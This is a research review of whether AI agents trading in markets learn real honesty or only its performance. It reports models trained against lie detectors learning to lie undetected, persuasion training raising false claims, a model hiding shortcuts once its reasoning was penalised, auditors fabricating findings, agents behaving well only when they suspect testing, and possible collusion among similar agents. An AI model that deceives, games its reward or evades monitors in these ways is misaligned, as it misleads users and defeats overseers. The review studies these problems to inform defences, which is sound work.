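The share of lies the detector caught mattered most, and catching more lies meant more false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one truthful answer in 1,000 caught about 68 percent of lies, while one that wrongly flagged one in 100 caught about 91 percent. A developer that wants to spare its reviewers false alarms could easily choose the first detector and end up with a model that mostly lies.

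GRPO also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

score = reward − β × distance from the reference model

With the 68 percent detector, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as β increased. With the 91 percent detector, β mattered much less. The penalty works like a higher cost of deception in Heller and Mohlin's model, because a model has to depart from its usual answers to find lies that the detector misses.

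Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and training methods that limit exploration, such as DPO. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. The original detector still had some value, because many of the deceptive models' answers scored well above truthful ones without triggering an alarm. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

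The successful models told the truth on new questions, when no detector was rewarding or punishing them. This looks more like dispositional honesty than the jacket sellers' behaviour did, because the sellers invented fewer claims only while their prompt included a note on what to change. But the new questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the models had no sign that the detector was gone. The experiment doesn't show what they would do if they could tell it was gone.

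The study also used only one dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Earlier training had already made these models fairly honest. Detectors became more accurate as models grew, but Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to find a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples. They also note that developers of reasoning models have been using smaller values of β.

### Training to please an audience

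The judge in that experiment was looking for lies, but the judges in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) were simulated customers, voters and social media users who chose the message they preferred. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, were told to stay truthful as they wrote product pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories. For each subject, 20 simulated people compared two messages, and training reinforced the one the majority chose. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

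El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of contests instead of 50. They used another model, GPT-4o, to count the messages that contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
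| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger by reporting relative increases, such as a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent rise in sales. The 14 percent is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more pitches out of the 1,024 tested. The 6.3 percent comes from a simpler version of the training, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. The summary's election figures also mix results, in this case from different models. Its social media figures come from the same model and training, and they are much stronger evidence, since Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024.

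Most of Llama's extra sales can't have come from lying. Only 2.6 percent of its trained pitches contained a false claim, so even if every one of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for less than half of the gain. The false claims may have been a side effect of some other change that raised sales. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, and the trained model's pitch called it "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description never mentioned. If audiences like specific details, training will favour them, and a model that doesn't know the details may make them up.

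El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's pitches, and the people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). The training therefore made pitches more persuasive to people too, though this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

The audience saw only the messages, chose once, and never learned what the watch case was made of, so the training could not penalize a message for being false. The results therefore apply best to claims that buyers never check. Llama's improvement on social media shows that even then false claims don't always spread, but El and Zou don't establish why Llama differed from Qwen.

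### Penalties that teach silence

A penalty can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

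One remedy is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let a model learn from answers that a monitor flags as cheating. They confine what it learns from those answers to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Hiding its cheating from the monitor earns the model no extra reward, because being flagged never lowers its reward. In tests with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters could remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

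A market has no obvious equivalent. When buyers distrust a seller they stop buying from it, so their verdict is the reward.

### Rewarding honesty directly

Some training seems to produce honesty beyond the situations it covers. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that rewarded models for truthfulness and other desirable traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on several broader tests of whether AI systems behave as intended. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in areas the training had not covered and resisted prompts meant to give it a harmful personality. They got much weaker results with other models, which they tentatively attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

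This is the most encouraging of the training results here for dispositional honesty, because a model that had learned only to satisfy one judge on one kind of question would probably not improve elsewhere. However, a model can also behave well in a new test because it recognises that it is being tested.

A model that behaves well while saying it suspects a test might have behaved well anyway, which would be dispositional honesty, or it might be behaving well because of the suspicion, which would be strategic or performed honesty. Its conduct looks the same in both cases.

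An evaluator could try to separate them by looking only at cases where the model shows no suspicion, but few may be left. For example, if a model voiced suspicion in 95 percent of 400 cases, only 20 would remain. A model that misbehaved in one unsuspecting case out of ten would still have a 12 percent chance of behaving well in all 20. The model might also have been suspicious in some of those 20 without writing it down. Penalising models for voicing suspicion could make this worse, since Google's training run suggests that a model may stop mentioning something but still act on it. The problem may also grow as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of unreleased models, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

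### One model and one judge

Training resembles selection in a population partly because later models can inherit the traits of earlier ones. This inheritance can be hard to stop. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied models that learn by imitating a teacher model's answers. For some sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed an unwanted trait from the student, such as a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts did not.

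Cundy and Gleave's detector stayed the same throughout training, so once a model had found lies the detector missed, those lies kept working. In a market, by contrast, buyers' agents that keep falling for the same lie lose money, and their owners may replace them with agents that don't. A population of judges might therefore come to catch lies that a fixed detector would keep missing.

Training the judge can cause problems too. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under the first two reward schemes, these auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but the auditors also had to investigate innocent models during training to keep false accusations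 rare. Rosu and Wang could include such models because they knew which ones were innocent. Buyers who exchange gossip usually don't know which sellers are innocent, and some buyers gain from a false accusation.

Lies could be harder to hide from many judges. If two detectors each catch 60 percent of lies and their misses are independent, at least one of them will catch 84 percent. That would raise the detection rate from the range where GRPO produced liars to the range where it mostly didn't. But training would then favour lies that both detectors miss, and there may be many of these if both detectors run on the same model.

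Populations may also recover from a period of bad judgement more easily than a single model. In the Price equation, a trait that no answer has can't become more common, whatever the judge rewards. If a model has almost stopped giving truthful answers, a better judge will therefore have very little to select. A market that has rewarded liars for years may still contain a few honest sellers whose customers know them well, and other owners could start copying those sellers once buyers learn to tell who is honest.

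## What do copying, cheap identities and readable internals change?

Biologists and economists developed the theory of reputation for animals and people. Each animal or person has one body, no exact copies and thoughts that nobody else can read. AI agents can differ in all three respects.

### Starting again under a new name

In the jacket market, a lie that gains $20 but would lose $100 in later sales if discovered is profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in five. That assumes the seller keeps its name. If it can drop a bad name and open a new account, discovery costs it only the sales it loses while establishing the new one. If that loss is $30, the lie is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below two in three.

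Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can change their names for free. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each round, a fraction α of players leave and newcomers replace them.

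If players had to keep their names, they could sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. With free names, a cheat simply returns as a newcomer, so newcomers have to be worse off than veterans. Under a strategy called "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans sometimes cheat them. In a large population that makes few mistakes, veterans must do this with probability

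1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

If a tenth of players leave each round, that is 58 percent of the time. A newcomer then loses about 0.05 on average in its first round, while a veteran earns about 1.06. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains an extra 1. It has a 90 percent chance of still being in the market in the next round, where it would start again as a newcomer and earn 1.11 less. The expected loss cancels the gain, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. The average payoff falls from 1 to 0.947.

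Friedman and Resnick proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which players always distrust newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large population somebody cheats by accident in almost every round. The loss from this distrust grows with turnover, reaching 11 percent when a fifth of players leave each round. Turnover could be high among AI agents, since owners can launch and retire them very quickly.

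An entry fee could replace the distrust, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor honest players. Suppose each player expects a benefit of 10 from its time in the market and can gain an extra 1 by cheating, and a rich player values money a hundredth as much as a poor one. Only a fee above 100 would stop the rich player from cheating and then paying to return, but no poor player would pay more than 10.

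Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each person at most one certificate per market, using encryption that prevents even the intermediary from learning which name the person uses. Players then distrust anyone without a certificate. For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to a person or company, because an owner limited to one name per agent could still get more names by creating more agents.

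These measures once again give strategic agents something to lose, but they don't reveal whether an agent is disposed to be honest. A patient agent that feigns honesty accepts the same initial losses as a truthful newcomer and can recover them later through undetected lies.

An owner can also run many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Fifty accounts can praise one another and slander a rival, as ALIGN's pair of slanderers did on a small scale. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that any useful reputation system that treats all names alike is vulnerable to this, because an attacker could copy the whole pattern of ratings among names it controls, with one of its own at the top. Buyers therefore have to give more weight to some raters, such as those they have dealt with before.

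### A name that outlives its agent

Names can also last longer than the agents behind them. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory, tools and the program that connects them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that an owner can replace any of these and keep the name, so that a good record earned by one agent protects another. Model providers also update their models without notice, which can change an agent's behaviour even if its owner does nothing.

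Suppose a buyer infers from a seller's record that the agent that earned it is 95 percent likely to be honest, but there is a 30 percent chance that the owner has since replaced that agent. If owners replace agents for innocent reasons, and 60 percent of replacements are honest, the chance that the current agent is honest is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent. If owners wait for a good record and then switch to a liar, that chance is 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 percent.

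An owner may be able to change how honest an agent is without replacing its model. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, one sentence in the prompt affected cheating far more than reputation did. An honest disposition therefore belongs to a particular combination of parts, including the model and the prompt. A seller's long record partly reflects whether its owner has found that combination worth keeping, which is strategic honesty on the owner's part.

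Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They argue in part that a model with fixed weights doesn't suffer from a bad rating or learn from it. An agent told in its prompt that it has been punished may express regret, but it doesn't retain the lesson once the prompt is removed.

This conclusion seems too strong, because selection doesn't require agents to feel anything. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents never learned how well they had done, yet the population changed a great deal. Bad ratings can change a population in the same way, as long as owners can't easily escape them. Hu and colleagues reply that owners will become harder to hold responsible as agents hire other agents or run without any owner, but they accept that today's services usually have an identifiable operator.

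They propose "configuration binding", which uses cryptography to tie an agent's name to its exact components, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear which changes should count. An agent that remembers its customers can never build a reputation if every new memory counts as a change. But if only a new model counts, an owner can edit an honest seller's prompt to make it lie and still keep the seller's reputation.

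### What one copy reveals about another

Many agents share a model. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it listed relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. When agents are close copies, one agent's behaviour is evidence about the others. Suppose a model lies in 1 percent of its listings. Checking 50 listings from one seller would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding a lie, but checking 50 from each of 20 identical sellers would almost certainly find one.

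A buyer could also run its own copy of a seller's model and see what the copy does when a lie would be profitable and nobody seems to be watching. Nobody can do this with a human seller, and the test would provide evidence of dispositional honesty that no public record contains. But the copy would need the same prompt and memory, and it might recognise the test. Even agents running the same model can behave differently, as DeepMind's 100 agents did when some cheated and others objected.

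Judging sellers by their model can also weaken each owner's reason to be honest. Suppose 20 sellers share a model, and buyers respond to one seller's lie by trusting all 20 less. If the sellers lose $100 in total, spread evenly, the liar loses only $5, so a lie that gains $20 is profitable even if it is certain to be discovered. But the model's developer may lose customers whenever any copy is caught lying, which gives it a reason to train the model to be honest.

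Similarity also affects how agents treat one another. A trader that expects its partner to reason exactly as it does may conclude that if it cheats, its partner will too. In the traders' game, cheating then looks unprofitable if the trader thinks its partner is more than one-third likely to make the same switch. The threshold is the same when cheats tend to meet each other. The argument is controversial because one trader's choice doesn't cause the other's.

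*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason this way. Each of nine models was given a score from 0 to 100 percent for its similarity to the other player, then played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, cheated essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose and always cooperated once it reached 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini cheated at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent but not at all at 100.

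The source of the score had little effect on the models' behavior. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the score was based on dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly disregarded such scores, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent.

Models also overestimated their similarity. Similarity scores based on how often their answers to a set of very difficult exam questions matched led to almost no cooperation. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they achieved about 62 percent of the possible gain from cooperating. An agent could exploit this by claiming to resemble its partner, which would take very little effort.

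Even if the agents really are similar, that encourages them to cooperate with each other, which is different from being honest with customers. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties.

### Judges that miss the same lies

If five judges each miss one lie in five and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss about 6 percent of lies. If all five run on the same model and make identical mistakes, they will miss 20 percent, so the extra judges add nothing. A seller with the same model can also test lies on its own copy of the judge until one passes. Shared models therefore favour performed honesty, much as a fixed detector did in Cundy and Gleave's training experiment.

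Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, try to limit the influence of such copies. Their system combines ten agents' answers to the same question, when up to three of the agents may be trying to make the group answer wrongly. It gives more weight to agents with good records, but it doesn't treat agreement among agents that share a model as independent evidence, and it caps the total influence of each such group. It also evaluates every new answer, so that an agent's good record alone isn't enough to get a bad answer accepted.

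MiniRep correctly answered 67 percent of 100 difficult maths problems without an attack and 62 percent on average under attack. The best of seven alternatives scored 59 and 54 percent. Results for programming and labelling emotions were mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so the results don't show how much the limit on copies helped.

Some of the attackers answered honestly until they had built a reputation and then began to lie, a clear case of performed honesty. In eight programming tests with such attackers, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, by one to three percentage points, and tied twice. These results show the value of still checking agents with good records.

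The same approach would be harder to use in a market. MiniRep relies on a registry that shows which agents share a model, and a dishonest owner might register an agent under the wrong model. Agents also can't work out by reasoning whether a particular jacket leaks, as they can when checking a maths answer.

### Reading an agent's motives

Inspecting an agent's internals could provide direct evidence of why it acted, which human judges lack. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. These carry information about what the model is computing, some of which never appears in its answer. In the envelope game, buyers could see which sellers had looked, so they could reward sellers for not calculating. Activations might reveal hidden calculation, for example if a seller's model considered whether buyers would notice the leak before it wrote "waterproof".

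One tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, such as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding suggests that judges could detect some cheating without relying on what an agent admits.

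Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations into ordinary language. Their method starts with two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
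3. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original.

Training doesn't directly reward the description for being true, so investigators need to confirm it by other means. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This could help distinguish a model that behaves well because it silently suspects a test from one that would behave well anyway.

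Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This trend is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

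Neither a probe nor a translation fully reveals an agent's motives. An agent may think about being found out because it is tempted to lie, or because it is explaining to a customer how reviews work. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training one model on many experiments with another, so that the first can answer questions such as whether the second has an objective it wouldn't admit to. That would come closer to scrutinizing motives, but it is still a research plan.

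If these tools become accurate, they could help dispositional honesty more than any human method of judging motives. In the earlier example, a judge had to expose calculating agents more than 1.7 times as often as it condemned sincere ones. A probe that exposed half of the calculating agents and condemned one sincere agent in twenty would have a ratio of ten. But if buyers chose sellers by their probe results, selection would also favour calculating agents whose activations the probe classified as honest. The ability to fool the probe could then spread, unless that ability took enough resources to satisfy Heller and Mohlin's condition.

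### Who gets to look?

Rival agents normally exchange only text, so a buyer or rival seller cannot inspect a seller's activations. The developer of a closed model can inspect the activations of every agent that runs on its servers, and an owner who runs an open model can inspect those of its own agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released tools that let outsiders study copies of popular open models. But to learn why a seller wrote a particular listing, a judge would need the activations from when the seller wrote it, and the owner has little reason to hand over incriminating ones.

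Developers could inspect the agents and publish verdicts. Because so many agents use a few model families, a handful of companies might be able to monitor much of the market. But buyers would then depend on companies that earn money from the sellers they judge. Inspection could also expose sellers' confidential plans. An independent inspector would reduce the conflict of interest but would still need access to the model.

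Sellers might also volunteer for inspection. Honest sellers would have less to fear from an accurate inspection than dishonest ones, so agreeing to it could signal honesty, as the money-back guarantee does. Buyers would still need to know that the inspected agent was the one selling the jackets. Hu and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could confirm an agent's configuration without revealing its details, which might partly solve this problem.

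### What the proposed systems record

Developers are already building ways for unfamiliar agents to identify and rate one another. Google introduced A2A, a protocol through which agents from different companies can communicate. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for identifying and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a more detailed system for agents that do software work. The table compares these with MiniRep:

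| System | What the name is attached to | What it records | Evidence about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | A description supplied with the agent | What the agent is said to offer | None |
| ERC-8004 | A blockchain wallet | Feedback from others | None, unless raters mention it |
| AgentReputation | An agent, with a separate card for each kind of work | Results, how strict each check was, and later disputes | Only misconduct that comes to light |
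| MiniRep | A registered agent and its model | Quality of answers and past suspicious behaviour | Signs of manipulation in its answers |

AgentReputation's main improvement is to record how well someone checked the work. Chishti and colleagues compare two agents. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 percent success rate in automated tests. The second has completed only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85 percent success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher for an important security audit. AgentReputation ignores the debugging records and ranks the second higher. It can also require an agent to put up collateral, which the agent loses if it performs badly. Chishti and colleagues describe a design and report no experiments.

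A record of strict checks would be useful in the jacket market, because fifty truthful descriptions of a zip are weak evidence that a seller will be honest about a leak, which is hard to detect. Separate cards make more sense for skill than for honesty. An agent that is good at debugging may be bad at security, but an agent that knowingly faked a debugging result gives buyers reason to distrust its security audits too. In Chishti and colleagues' example, a violation during an audit appears on the agent's security card. Buyers could use that violation as evidence of character only if they saw it whatever work the agent was applying for, and knew whether it was a lie or a mistake.
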